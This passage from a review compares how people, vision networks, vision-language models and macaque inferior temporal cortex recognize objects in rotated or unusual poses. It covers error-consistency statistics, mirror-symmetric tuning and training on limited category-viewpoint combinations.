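The tested networks did worse on poses that EfficientNet, which was not tested, had misnamed. They averaged 54.2 per cent on these, close to guessing, compared with 80.0 per cent on the poses it had named correctly. Misnamed poses made up 47 per cent of the rotated images, although Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on unusual poses at only 14.5 per cent, based on ObjectPose. If misnamed poses had made up that share of the rotated images, the networks would have averaged about 76 per cent.

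The researchers reply to the criticism that they picked images to make networks fail by saying that their conclusion also holds on the poses EfficientNet got right. People with unlimited time were nearly 100 per cent correct on these poses, and the best network scored 82 per cent. This is a good answer, although the wrong labels still came from a network.

The reply does not support their other claim, that a 40-millisecond flash lowers people's accuracy to that of networks. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the rotated images that EfficientNet got right and those it got wrong, so the 40-millisecond group probably scored around 70 per cent on the ones it got right. The networks averaged 80 per cent on those images. The close match between 69.8 and 67.1 per cent therefore depends partly on how many of EfficientNet's failures the test included.

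People also saw every picture twice, and seeing an object once makes it easier to recognize later. Ollikka and colleagues expect this advantage to be negligible because the unlimited task was so easy. The advantage could hardly explain a lead of more than 30 points over the networks. But the second session also showed the labels from the start, so people could look for the parts that distinguish a stretcher from a matchstick. Some of the gain from 88.4 to 98.9 per cent may come from the labels or the earlier look rather than the extra time. The gain from 69.8 to 88.4 per cent is better evidence for the effect of extra time, since it compares two groups who saw the pictures for the first time under otherwise identical conditions.

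The artificial look of the renderings cannot explain the networks' drop in accuracy. When the researchers turned the objects only 10 degrees from upright, the five networks scored between 91.1 and 100 per cent.

### Vision-language models of 2024

Ollikka and colleagues gave the same test to six vision-language models and to the contrastive model SigLIP. Developers have since released successors to all seven, so these results are for older models.

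| Model | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Claude 3 Opus could score below 50 per cent because the researchers counted any reply other than one of the two labels as wrong. They left out a few images for which Gemini's safety filter blocked the answer. Swapping the order of the labels made no difference, but rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95 to 91 per cent and raised GPT-4o's from 76 to 78 on the poses that EfficientNet had misnamed.

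The two Gemini models matched people who had unlimited time, but the study does not establish why. Like a person, a vision-language model receives the picture together with the labels, so it might reinterpret the picture to see which label fits. Gemini might also have trained on more images of rotated objects, or on these very objects, since the 3D models were available online. Google had published too little about the training for the researchers to check this.

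In tests by Ollikka and colleagues, SigLIP and GPT-4o beat the best vision network by about 14 points. This suggests that training-set size or the use of text made a difference, although Ollikka and colleagues conclude that neither did, except in Gemini's case.

### Errors on the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. To compare their errors, Ollikka and colleagues used error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa. It starts from the observed agreement c_obs, the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Some agreement would occur by chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

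c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person is right on 70 per cent of the images and a network on 67 per cent. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.70 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.568, or 56.8 per cent of the images. If they actually agree on 60 per cent, kappa is (0.60 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568), or about 0.07. Kappa would be 1 if they made errors on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors were unrelated.

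The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of people in the 40-millisecond group. The way the researchers chose the images probably explains part of this. If two networks scored 80 per cent on one half of the images and 54 per cent on the other, with unrelated errors within each half, their kappa over the whole set would still be about 0.08, because both would do worse on the half that EfficientNet failed. The significance test also treats 30 pairs of observers as independent, although every pair includes at least one of the same five networks.

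Guessing also weakens the comparison. By the earlier formula, people who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds were guessing on about 60 per cent of the rotated objects, and random guesses reduce a person's consistency with any other observer, including another person. Ollikka and colleagues report that people's errors were indeed less predictable than the networks'. The low consistency between people and networks shows that the networks had trouble with particular images that were not especially hard for people at a glance, but it is weaker evidence that the two recognize objects by different processes.

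Other studies suggest what counts as a high kappa. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group the elements of a picture, pairs of people averaged only 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. In *LAION-C* (2025), which used distorted images, kappa between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

Kappa also depends on accuracy, despite the correction for chance. If a person is right on 98 per cent of images and a network on 70 per cent, kappa cannot exceed about 0.09, even if the network also fails on every image the person misses. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency in earlier research to such differences in accuracy. This is less of a problem for Ollikka and colleagues, who used the 40-millisecond group because its accuracy was close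 to the networks'.

With only 96 rotated images, a single kappa value is also imprecise. In the worked example, the standard error would be about 0.12, larger than the kappa of 0.07. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) estimates this kind of error by recalculating kappa on random resamples of the data. It concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but kappa is too unstable to distinguish between models.

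Ollikka and colleagues infer from the errors on individual images that people rely more on an object's structure and networks on its details. All five networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, probably because its thin legs look like matches, whereas most people saw from the overall shape that it couldn't be one. People did worse than the networks on a jellyfish whose outline resembled a lampshade. The networks may have used the pattern on its body. The researchers acknowledge that testing their explanation would require changing the objects' textures separately from their shapes.

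### What people gain from more time

When people saw the images for 40 milliseconds instead of an unlimited time, their accuracy was 8 points lower for upright objects and 29 points lower for rotated ones. Poor visibility would presumably affect both about equally, so rotated objects seem to need more processing. Ollikka and colleagues consider three explanations.

One explanation is that evidence accumulates. Some visual information, such as fine detail, reach the brain's visual areas later than the rest, and a longer look also averages out noise in the signals. A second explanation is recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. The brain's first response to an image runs mostly in one direction, and the researchers cite evidence that masks disrupt the feedback that follows. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual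 poses* had already proposed that recurrence explains the longer naming times Jolicoeur found. The third explanation is that people move their eyes to inspect one part of the object after another.

Eye movements cannot account for the gain between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because people typically need about 250 milliseconds to start one. They could contribute to the later gain, along with the visible labels and the earlier look at the picture. Accumulation and recurrence are harder to tell apart, because a mask that arrives after 40 milliseconds would cut both short, and recurrent circuits may be how the brain accumulates evidence. An experiment could show every picture for 40 milliseconds and vary only the delay before the mask, so that longer delays would give people more time to process the picture without seeing it for longer.

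Ollikka and colleagues give two explanations for why their results differ from those of Geirhos and colleagues, who found in 2021 that networks were closing the gap with people on distorted images. The explanation that fits better is that blur and colour changes alter an image locally, while a new pose alters its overall structure. The other is that people in the 2021 study saw each image for 200 milliseconds. This time limit is unlikely to be the main reason, because people in the new study were already 21 points ahead of the networks at 150 milliseconds.

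### Networks that could learn from rotated views

Networks had earlier matched people in a similar test. Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, asked 26 people to classify rendered objects as airplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles or ships. Each picture appeared for 25 milliseconds, followed by a 25-millisecond blank and then a mask. The objects varied in size, position, in-plane rotation and rotation in depth, at seven levels from no variation to a large amount.

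On a plain background, almost all of the eight networks did as well as people at every level. On natural backgrounds, at the highest level, two of them did not differ significantly from people and most of the rest did worse. An additional network with 19 layers did better than people at that level.

The main difference from the later study is the extra training before the test. Kheradpisheh and colleagues took features from networks trained on ImageNet and trained a new classifier on them, using 300 images per category that varied as much as the test images. Each category had only about 16 object models, and the researchers split the images at random, so most test images must have shown an object that also appeared in the training images. People had only a few practice trials. The result shows that the networks' features contained enough information to sort rotated objects into five categories.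 Ollikka and colleagues tested the labels that networks give without this extra training.

The 2016 study also reports that the three networks closest to people in accuracy made errors that were difficult to distinguish from people's. It measured how often each category was mistaken for another, so this result is compatible with the low consistency in the later study. A person and a network might both label one ship in ten an airplane but never mislabel the same ship.

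A companion study, *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation Make Object Recognition Harder* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016), tested each kind of change separately on 89 people and two networks, using four object categories. Rotation in depth was the hardest change for both, followed by size, in-plane rotation and position. When the researchers removed rotation in depth from the most difficult pictures on natural backgrounds, people's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. The networks were more accurate than people overall, but they again had a classifier trained on similar views.

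### Viewing time on ObjectNet

Photographs allow a broader test but less control over pose. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, collected 200,382 answers to 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet. They cropped each photograph to the object and showed it for 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, followed by a mask. People then chose among 50 categories, so a guess had a 2 per cent chance of being right. Seven people saw each image at each duration. The researchers define an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers recognized it.

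The two collections were about equally hard for people, although ObjectNet is much harder for networks trained on ImageNet. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) had reported the same result for people at an earlier stage of the project.

Most networks were much less accurate on images that people needed longer to recognize, and the gap between their ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was wider there. In the laboratory, people given 10 seconds recognized even the hardest images almost perfectly. Making networks larger mostly improved their results on easy images, which account for nearly 90 per cent of a typical benchmark score. The exception was CLIP, whose larger versions also narrowed the gap on hard images, though this trend seemed to weaken at the largest sizes.

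It is unclear how much of this is due to pose. The images that needed longer viewing also had poor lighting, hidden parts or blur. When Mayo and colleagues compared viewing times with existing labels for pose, lighting and other properties of the ImageNet photographs, they found no correlation. ImageNet contains few unusual poses, so comparing viewing times with the rotations requested from ObjectNet's photographers would be more informative.

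### Comparisons on other tasks in 2026

The newest comparisons of people and networks test how well they match objects and report rotations, and the two tasks give opposite results. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people and networks picked out the one object that didn't match the others. VGGT, a multi-view model, scored 83.0 per cent and people scored 78.9 per cent, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

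*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested whether people and vision-language models could judge how far an object had turned. People were right 93.3 per cent of the time when comparing the turn with 90 degrees and 88.9 per cent when giving a rough angle. Nine openly available models averaged 37.1 and 39.2 per cent on the same two tasks, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. However, the models could usually tell that the object had turned.

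## Viewpoint tolerance in the primate visual system and in network layers

Accuracy measures whether an observer recognized a rotated object, but not the processing steps that led to the answer. To study those steps, researchers record the responses of neurons in monkeys and of units in networks. They measure viewpoint tolerance, the degree to which a response to an object persists when the viewpoint changes.

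Primates recognize objects mainly through the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that runs from V1 at the back of the brain through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). A typical V1 neuron responds to an edge at a particular angle in a tiny part of the scene, so turning a mug slightly can stop it responding. Many IT neurons respond to more complicated shapes over a much larger area. For *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026), researchers placed 15 or 16 arrays of 64 electrodes along the ventral stream in each of two macaques. The category of a picture was easiest to read from IT, where the signal peaked about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, later than in the areas before IT.

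### Untangling

An image produces a list of firing rates, one for each neuron, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As a mug turns, its point moves, and all its views together form a surface. DiCarlo and Cox argued in 2007 that the surfaces of different objects are tangled together in the early visual areas, and that the ventral stream gradually untangles them. By IT, a simple linear rule can tell the objects apart:

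w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ > θ

Here rᵢ is the firing rate of neuron i, wᵢ is its weight and θ is a threshold. If the sum exceeds the threshold, the answer is "mug". A single neuron that receives signals from the others could do roughly this calculation.

Suppose a mug produces firing rates of (1, 1) in two early neurons from one view and (5, 5) from another, while a kettle produces (1, 5) and (5, 1). No weighted sum of the two rates, compared with a threshold, can separate the mug from the kettle, because the four points form a square with each object's two views at opposite corners. A later neuron that responds to the absolute difference between the two rates would fire at 0 for both views of the mug and at 4 for both views of the kettle, so a threshold of 2 would separate them.

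According to *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* (2023), DiCarlo and colleagues proposed that each small group of neurons makes its output slightly less tangled than its input, and that this repeats at every stage. HMAX, a model by Riesenhuber and Poggio, does this by alternating two operations. Some units are selective because they respond only to a combination of features, while others are tolerant because they respond when any one of several inputs is active.

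Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) found in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates* that linear rules applied to responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex accurately predicted how well people did on 64 recognition tests. This shows that IT contains the necessary information in a simple form, although it doesn't prove that the brain reads it this way.

### Training a readout on one view and testing it on another

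A program finds the weights from labelled examples. If the examples include every view, a high score doesn't show that the responses generalize to new views, so a stricter test trains the rule on one view and tests it on another. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, used this test with 111 IT neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw pictures of 45 animals and man-made objects for 200 milliseconds each and had not been trained on them. Each object appeared in profile, the view in which its image was longest, and in an oblique view about 45 degrees away.

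For 84 of the 111 neurons, the responses to the 45 objects in one view correlated significantly with the responses in the other. Some of this tolerance is already in the image, since a wine glass looks the same from every side. To allow for this, Ratan Murty and Arun calculated

(O − V) / (O + V)

where O is the change between two objects and V is the change between two views. The index is 1 if only the object matters and −1 if only the view does. It averaged 0.09 for the pixels and 0.34 for IT, so the ventral stream had added tolerance.

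They then trained linear rules on the firing rates in successive 20-millisecond periods. The table shows how long after the picture appeared each rule was most accurate.

| What the rule had to report | 22 objects with strong foreshortening | 23 objects with weak foreshortening |
|---|---|---|
| Which view (profile or oblique) | 80 ms | 100 ms |
| Which object, after training on the same view | 100 ms | 100 ms |
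| Which object, after training on the other view | 140 ms | 120 ms |

For objects that foreshorten strongly, such as a motorbike, IT responses grouped pictures first by view and only later by object. The early grouping probably reflects the shape of the picture, because oblique views are narrower than profiles. The tolerance was also only partial, because the rules were less accurate on a new view than on the view they were trained on.

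The exact delays are uncertain. When the researchers recalculated the strong-foreshortening results with random resamples of the neurons, the peak for a new view came after the peak for reporting the view in 97 per cent of resamples, and after the peak for a familiar view in only 83 per cent. They report very small p-values for both differences, but the test treats the resamples as if they were independent data.

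A second experiment used 23 neurons and six objects, each shown in seven views up to 150 degrees from profile. Ratan Murty and Arun excluded the 90-degree view from the analysis because it severely obscured what the object was. Networks did worst on ObjectPose at a similar, end-on view, so the experiment doesn't show whether IT handles such views any better. The rule for naming objects was also trained on all the remaining views, which makes this a weaker test of generalization than the first experiment.

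Outlines seem to provide much of the tolerance. In a third experiment, when objects were shown as silhouettes, the readout across views stayed as accurate for objects that foreshorten strongly but became much less accurate for rounder ones. A motorbike has a distinctive outline from many angles, while a kettle's distinctive features are more often inside its outline. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *Effect of silhouetting and inversion on view invariance*, again found that outlines were the main source of tolerance, and that the tolerance wasn't specialized for a particular orientation of the object. IT responses to an object resembled responses to its silhouette early on and responses to its upside-down version later.

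The brain may not need a three-dimensional model to match such outlines. If a program stretches an oblique picture of a motorbike until it is as wide as the profile, the two nearly coincide. The 2015 study measured how strongly this method and IT each grouped views of the same object. The method's correlation with IT was 0.38, compared with 0.35 for HMAX, 0.31 for unstretched pixels and 0.05 for a model of V1. All of these correlations are modest, and the data were not enough to show whether stretching or HMAX matched IT better.

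*A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* (2017) reports that IT neurons became tolerant of changes in size and position before changes in in-plane rotation and viewpoint. Hidden surfaces cannot explain the delay for in-plane rotation because, as *Cortical mechanisms of sensory learning and object recognition* (2008) points out, the rotated image still contains everything needed for a match. Deep networks developed these tolerances in a similar order, but across layers rather than over time.

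### Neurons that prefer particular views

Neurons can be much less tolerant of viewpoint when the objects are artificial. In 1995, Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio reported recordings from monkeys trained extensively to recognize new computer-generated objects, including bent wires. Most IT neurons that had become selective for one of these objects fired fastest at a particular view, and their firing declined gradually as the object turned away from it. Very few responded equally to every view.

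The monkeys nevertheless learned to recognize some of the objects from any angle. Different neurons responded most strongly to different views of the same object, so together they could cover the full range. This fits the interpolation theory, in which people recognize an object by combining evidence from several stored views.

Ratan Murty and Arun think the difference between their results and these comes from the objects. A small turn can completely change the image of a bent wire, but it usually changes the image of a dog or a car more predictably. Tolerance also depends on training and on where in IT the neurons are. *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex* (Okamura, Fukano and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier recordings in which single neurons tolerated rotations of 30 to 60 degrees after monkeys had learned to tell similar objects apart.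 Neurons in the front part of IT had this tolerance, but those in the back part didn't.

### From one view to both profiles in the face patches

Faces show the steps towards tolerance most clearly, because macaques have several separate patches of IT that respond mainly to faces. Freiwald and Tsao recorded from three stages of this system in 2010. Their pictures included 25 people seen from the front, in both half-profiles and in both full profiles. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, describe what they found:

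| Face patch | Typical response |
|---|---|
| ML/MF, in the middle | Depends on the view, and differs between left and right profiles |
| AL, further forward | Depends on the view, but is similar for left and right profiles |
| AM, furthest forward | Depends on the person, and hardly on the view |

Responses in AL are mirror-symmetric, so they carry information about how far a head has turned from the front but little about whether it has turned left or right. Neurons also responded later in each successive patch, as they would if each stage built on the one before.

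People may have a similar stage, but researchers disagree about the evidence. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) cites a brain-imaging study that found mirror-symmetric responses in one human face area but not in an earlier one. It also includes the objection that simpler properties of the pictures could explain such results. For example, brightness and contrast are often similar in left and right profiles.

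Full viewpoint tolerance is rare in nearby regions that respond to bodies. *Keypoint-based modeling reveals fine-grained body pose tuning in superior temporal sulcus neurons* (2025) used eight views of each posture to test whether a neuron that responded to a posture would respond equally when the whole body turned. Few neurons seemed fully tolerant, and a model that ignored viewpoint predicted the responses less well than models that included it.

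### Why pose information can grow along with identity

Recordings published in 2016 used pictures of 64 objects against unrelated background photographs. Linear rules estimated the objects' position, pose and size more accurately from IT than from V4, an earlier area. The opposite would be expected for pose if the ventral stream made objects recognizable by discarding it. Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, cite the recordings as evidence that IT responses contain information about all three properties.

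IT receives its visual information mostly through earlier areas, so it can make pose information easier to read but can't create information that those areas lack. A V1 neuron might respond to the edge of a mug's handle, but the same edge could belong to a kettle or to the wallpaper, so no fixed set of weights on such responses would give the pose of many objects on many backgrounds. Once later areas have separated the object from its surroundings, a linear rule can read both its identity and its pose.

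Networks show a similar effect. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, training a network only to categorize objects also improved estimates of the objects' position from the network's responses, even though the aim was to make it ignore position.

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish two ways to keep an object's pose from interfering with its identification. Responses can be invariant, meaning they change less when the pose changes, or factorized, meaning they change in directions that don't affect how identity is represented. In the simplest case of factorization, one group of neurons would signal the object and another its pose.

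They measure both by dividing up the variance in the responses. Let a be the variance that pose causes in the directions used by other properties such as identity, b the variance that it causes elsewhere, and c the variance caused by the other properties. Then

factorization = 1 − a / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (a + b) / (a + b + c)

With a = 1, b = 9 and c = 10, factorization is 0.9 and invariance is 0.5. Reducing b to 1 lowers factorization to 0.5 and raises invariance to 0.83. Pose interferes with identity by the same amount in both cases, because a hasn't changed, but the responses carry a much stronger signal about pose when b is 9.

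In an existing set of recordings, invariance and factorization both increased from V4 to IT. Lindsey and Issa then reduced factorization by mathematically altering the data so that differences between objects overlapped more with differences between pictures of the same object. Invariance and average firing rates stayed the same, but linear rules became much worse at identifying the objects, so factorization contributes a lot to the readout. However, pose and background varied together in these pictures, so the result doesn't measure the contribution of pose alone.

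The researchers could vary each property separately in networks. Training increased the factorization of pose, viewpoint, background and lighting in the final layer. It usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced invariance to pose and viewpoint. Networks that factorized these properties more strongly tended to better match 12 neural and behavioural datasets from monkeys and people. Greater invariance to pose or viewpoint didn't consistently improve the match.

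IT could still encode pose differently for each object. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether IT responses are equivariant to rotation. They showed one monkey 20 objects from 50 viewpoints spread over a sphere. For each object, they searched the responses of 29 neurons for three dimensions that rotated with the viewpoint. The best match was better than chance, but no better than in a late layer of AlexNet and worse than in the pixels.

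The researchers also tried to read the viewpoint from networks trained on ImageNet. This worked for most networks when the readout had been trained on other views of the same object, but no network did better than chance on an object left out of the readout's training. The IT result is less certain because it comes from few neurons in one animal, and a larger sample might reveal more equivariance.

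### Successive views and late responses

The brain could learn which views show the same object from the order in which they appear. When someone turns a mug in their hand, the next image is nearly always another view of the mug, so neurons could become tolerant to changes in viewpoint by learning to respond similarly to images that follow each other.

Li and DiCarlo tested this idea in 2008 by replacing an object at a particular position with a different one while monkeys were moving their eyes towards it. After about an hour, IT neurons had begun to lose their usual preference between the two objects at that position. This is direct evidence that experience changes tolerance to position, but the experiment didn't test viewpoint. Ratan Murty and Arun also note that learned associations between particular views don't explain why IT tolerates new views of objects the monkey has never seen.

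Kar and colleagues (2019) collected hundreds of images that people and monkeys recognized better than a standard feedforward network, which passes signals in one direction only. The information needed to identify the object appeared in IT about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for images that both the primates and the network recognized well. Standard feedforward networks predicted these late responses poorly. Networks with recurrent connections and much deeper feedforward networks predicted them better.

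Kar and colleagues see the delay as evidence that recurrence matters for recognition. This would fit the finding that people recognize rotated objects more accurately with more viewing time, but Kar and colleagues' images were hard for many reasons, of which rotation was only one. The success of deeper networks also shows that a late response could come from extra feedforward steps. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* addresses this with simultaneous recordings. For each moment and delay, it tests whether V4 activity helps predict IT activity beyond what IT's own earlier activity predicts. The study argues that processing along the stream is more dynamic than a single forward pass, even though information peaks in each area in the expected order.

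### Mirror symmetry in convolutional networks

Farzmahdi and colleagues looked in AlexNet for stages like those of the face patches. AlexNet is a convolutional network, so its early layers apply the same small filters at every position to map where each feature occurs. Its last layers are fully connected, so each unit in them can combine information from the whole picture.

They rendered 225 objects in nine categories, each from nine angles between left and right profile. For each layer, they measured the difference between its responses to every pair of views, then replaced one view in each pair with its mirror view and measured again. The correlation between the two sets of differences is the mirror-symmetry index. The index is high if the responses change with the view but are the same for mirror views, and near zero if they don't change with the view at all.

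For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. Cars and boats had a high index from the start, because their front and back halves also look alike. Fruits and flowers, which look similar from all sides, had a low index throughout. The index did not jump in this way in an untrained AlexNet.

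The proposed explanation has two steps. Training first makes the feature maps approximately equivariant to reflection, so that a mirrored picture produces a mirrored map. The next layer then adds up each map over the whole picture, and the total is the same for a map and its mirror image. If g mirrors an image or map, f produces the maps and h adds them up, then

h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))

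Replacing the fully connected layer with an average of each map gave almost the same index, which supports the second step. To test the first step, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained four copies of a smaller network on different images and labels, none of which were meant to teach the networks about faces.

| Training set | Should mirror images get the same label? | Mirror symmetry for faces |
|---|---|---|
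| Photographs of animals and vehicles | Yes | High |
| House-number digits | No, because most digits are asymmetric | Very low |
| The same digits, half of them mirrored | Yes | High |
| The same mirrored digits, in 10 extra categories | No | Low |

The last two networks saw the same images, so the difference between them must come from the labels. The requirement to treat mirror images alike is what matters, and experience with faces isn't necessary. The trained AlexNet also tolerated left-right mirroring better than upside-down mirroring, and a 90-degree rotation least of all, as one would expect from training on upright photographs.

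AlexNet's layers also matched the face patches in order. Farzmahdi and colleagues tested whether face pictures that produced similar responses in AlexNet also did so in Freiwald and Tsao's recordings. ML/MF best matched the last convolutional layers, AL the first fully connected layer, and AM the fully connected layers in general.

### Competing explanations and mismatches

Leibo and colleagues had explained the symmetry in AL with a model that learns without labels. They showed it faces turning from side to side, and it strengthened connections between units that were active together. This learning picks out the main patterns of variation in the images. Because faces are symmetric, each pattern either stays the same or reverses its sign when the image is mirrored, so the strength of the response is the same for both profiles.

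Their model is more plausible in one respect, because it does not need thousands of labelled pictures, which young monkeys never get. But it is symmetric only about the centre of the picture, whereas AL neurons and the convolutional networks tolerate changes in a face's position. In a third model, by Yildirim and colleagues, symmetry appeared in a network that learned to recover a face's three-dimensional shape and texture. Farzmahdi and colleagues argue that all these models combine features across the picture. Other researchers point to the brain's anatomy, because connections between its two halves link neurons that respond to mirror-image positions.

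Baek and colleagues found mirror-symmetric units in untrained networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed this but showed that the original criterion also accepted many asymmetric units. Under a stricter criterion, a trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units as untrained ones. Other models have gone from view-specific to view-tolerant responses without a mirror-symmetric stage, so a match with AL does not prove that the brain needs this stage to recognize faces from any angle.

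The match is weakest at the end of the sequence. AM responds similarly to all views of a person, whereas AlexNet's fully connected layers remain strongly mirror-symmetric, so AlexNet has no clear counterpart to this stage. ViT, which isn't convolutional, doesn't show the jump in mirror symmetry. Farzmahdi and colleagues left out the recordings of heads seen from above, below and behind, so the comparison covers only turns to the left and right, not the tipped poses on which networks perform worst.

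Other animals may recognize rotated objects without a stage like AM. In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (2025), rats learned to tell two objects apart from the front, then practised separately with changes in size and with rotations of up to 60 degrees. They did better than chance on almost all the new combinations of size and rotation, though less well on larger changes. The middle layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network, best matched the rats' pattern of accuracy.

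Mirror symmetry for objects other than faces is still a prediction in the primate brain. If Farzmahdi and colleagues are right, neurons at the same stage as AL should respond similarly to the left and right sides of a chair, even in a monkey that has never seen a chair.

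## What networks learn when training covers only some viewpoints

A collection of photographs may show toy cars from every side but mugs almost always upright. If a network learned from the cars that turning an object doesn't change what it is, it might recognize an upside-down mug without training on one. Web photographs are a poor test of this, because nobody knows exactly which views they contain. Researchers therefore build smaller training sets and control which combinations of object and viewpoint they include.

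### A grid with missing combinations

The grid below shows the design with four everyday categories. The network trains on the cells marked "train", and the researchers test it on the cells marked "test".

| | Front | Side | Back | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | test | train | train | unused |
| Kettle | unused | test | train | train |
| Shoe | train | unused | test | train |
| Chair | train | train | unused | test |

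The training set includes every category and every viewpoint, but not every combination of the two. For example, the network trains on mugs from the side and shoes from the front, but never on mugs from the front.

The researchers can vary the number of combinations while keeping the number of images fixed. With 1,200 training images, the eight training cells get 150 each. Adding the four unused cells reduces this to 100 each. If accuracy on the test cells then rises, extra images can't be the reason.

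Training on more combinations of object and viewpoint might help because each added combination makes viewpoint alone a less reliable way to identify the object. Suppose each object appeared from only one viewpoint and each viewpoint showed only one object, so that every mug appeared from the side and every side view showed a mug. A network could then label every training picture correctly by recognizing only the viewpoint, but it would label a kettle seen from the side as a mug.

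### More combinations from the same number of images

Madan, Henry and colleagues ran this experiment on several data sets in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2020; journal version 2022). CNNs are convolutional networks. In each data set, they withheld one combination per row and column for testing. The table lists the four main data sets. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit's position or size takes the place of viewpoint.

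| Data set | Categories | "Viewpoints" | Withheld combinations | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M, photographs | 6 kinds of toy vehicle | 6 directions around the object | 6 of 36 | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars, renderings | 5 car models | 5 ranges of 18°, from front to side | 5 of 25 | 3,400 |
| MNIST-Position | 9 digits | 9 positions | 9 of 81 | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | 9 digits | 9 sizes | 9 of 81 | 54,000 |

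The Biased-Cars dataset shows cars on realistic streets, under varied lighting and partly blocked by trees and pedestrians. All the networks started from random weights, so they had no earlier training that could have included the withheld views.

The networks had to predict both the object's category and its viewpoint. The main score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either one is low. A network that gets 90 per cent of the categories and 40 per cent of the viewpoints right scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60 per cent.

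Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially on all four data sets as the number of training combinations grew, although the number of images stayed the same. Accuracy on new images of the trained combinations fell somewhat, probably because each category and viewpoint had become more varied. A researcher who tested only on the trained combinations would have concluded that the less varied training set was better.

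The rise was consistent for the combined score, but not always for category or viewpoint accuracy alone. Madan and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of combinations. The inconsistency makes the result a little less certain for category accuracy.

Adding combinations could also help simply because some of the new training views are close to the withheld ones. To check this, the researchers started with the training viewpoints closest to the withheld ones and then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose. They also tested the car networks on views between the side and the back, which training had not included for any car. Networks trained on more combinations again named the cars more accurately.

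### Separate and shared networks

A network that predicts both category and viewpoint can use the same layers for both tasks and split only at the end. Many engineers expect sharing layers to help, since knowing which way a car faces could make the car easier to identify. Madan and colleagues compared these shared networks with pairs of separate networks, one for each task.

The shared networks did as well as the separate ones or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks were far more accurate on withheld combinations in all five network designs. In networks split after the first, second or third block of layers, accuracy on withheld combinations fell gradually as the tasks shared more layers.

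Having twice as many units in total doesn't explain why the two separate networks did better than the shared one. Making every layer of the shared network four times as wide didn't close the gap, even when the separate networks were so narrow that together they had only an eighth as many units. Training on one task and then the other didn't close it either.

An ordinary image classifier trains only on categories, so it resembles the category half of a separate pair. The result suggests that one possible remedy, teaching the classifier to report viewpoint with the same layers, may make it worse at naming objects in unfamiliar combinations of category and viewpoint.

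### Units that respond to a category from any viewpoint

To explain the difference, Madan and colleagues measured how each unit in the last convolutional layer responded to every cell of the grid. They scaled the responses to lie between 0 and 1 and found each unit's preferred category, the row with the highest average. If a is the unit's average response to that category and b its average response to the others, then

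selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest response to the preferred category across viewpoints)

specialization = √(selectivity × invariance)

Suppose a unit responds to the mug with 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 across the four viewpoints, and with 0.1 on average to everything else. Its selectivity, invariance and specialization are all 0.8. A second unit responds fully to a mug from the side and to nothing else. Its selectivity is 1, but its invariance and specialization are both zero. It can identify a mug from the side, a view included in training, but can't help with the withheld view from the front.

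Swapping the rows and columns gives the same scores for units that detect a viewpoint regardless of the object. No unit can detect both category and viewpoint well in this way, because a unit that responds only to mugs cannot respond equally to all categories. In the shared networks, about half the units came to favour category and half viewpoint, while all the units in each separate network favoured that network's task.

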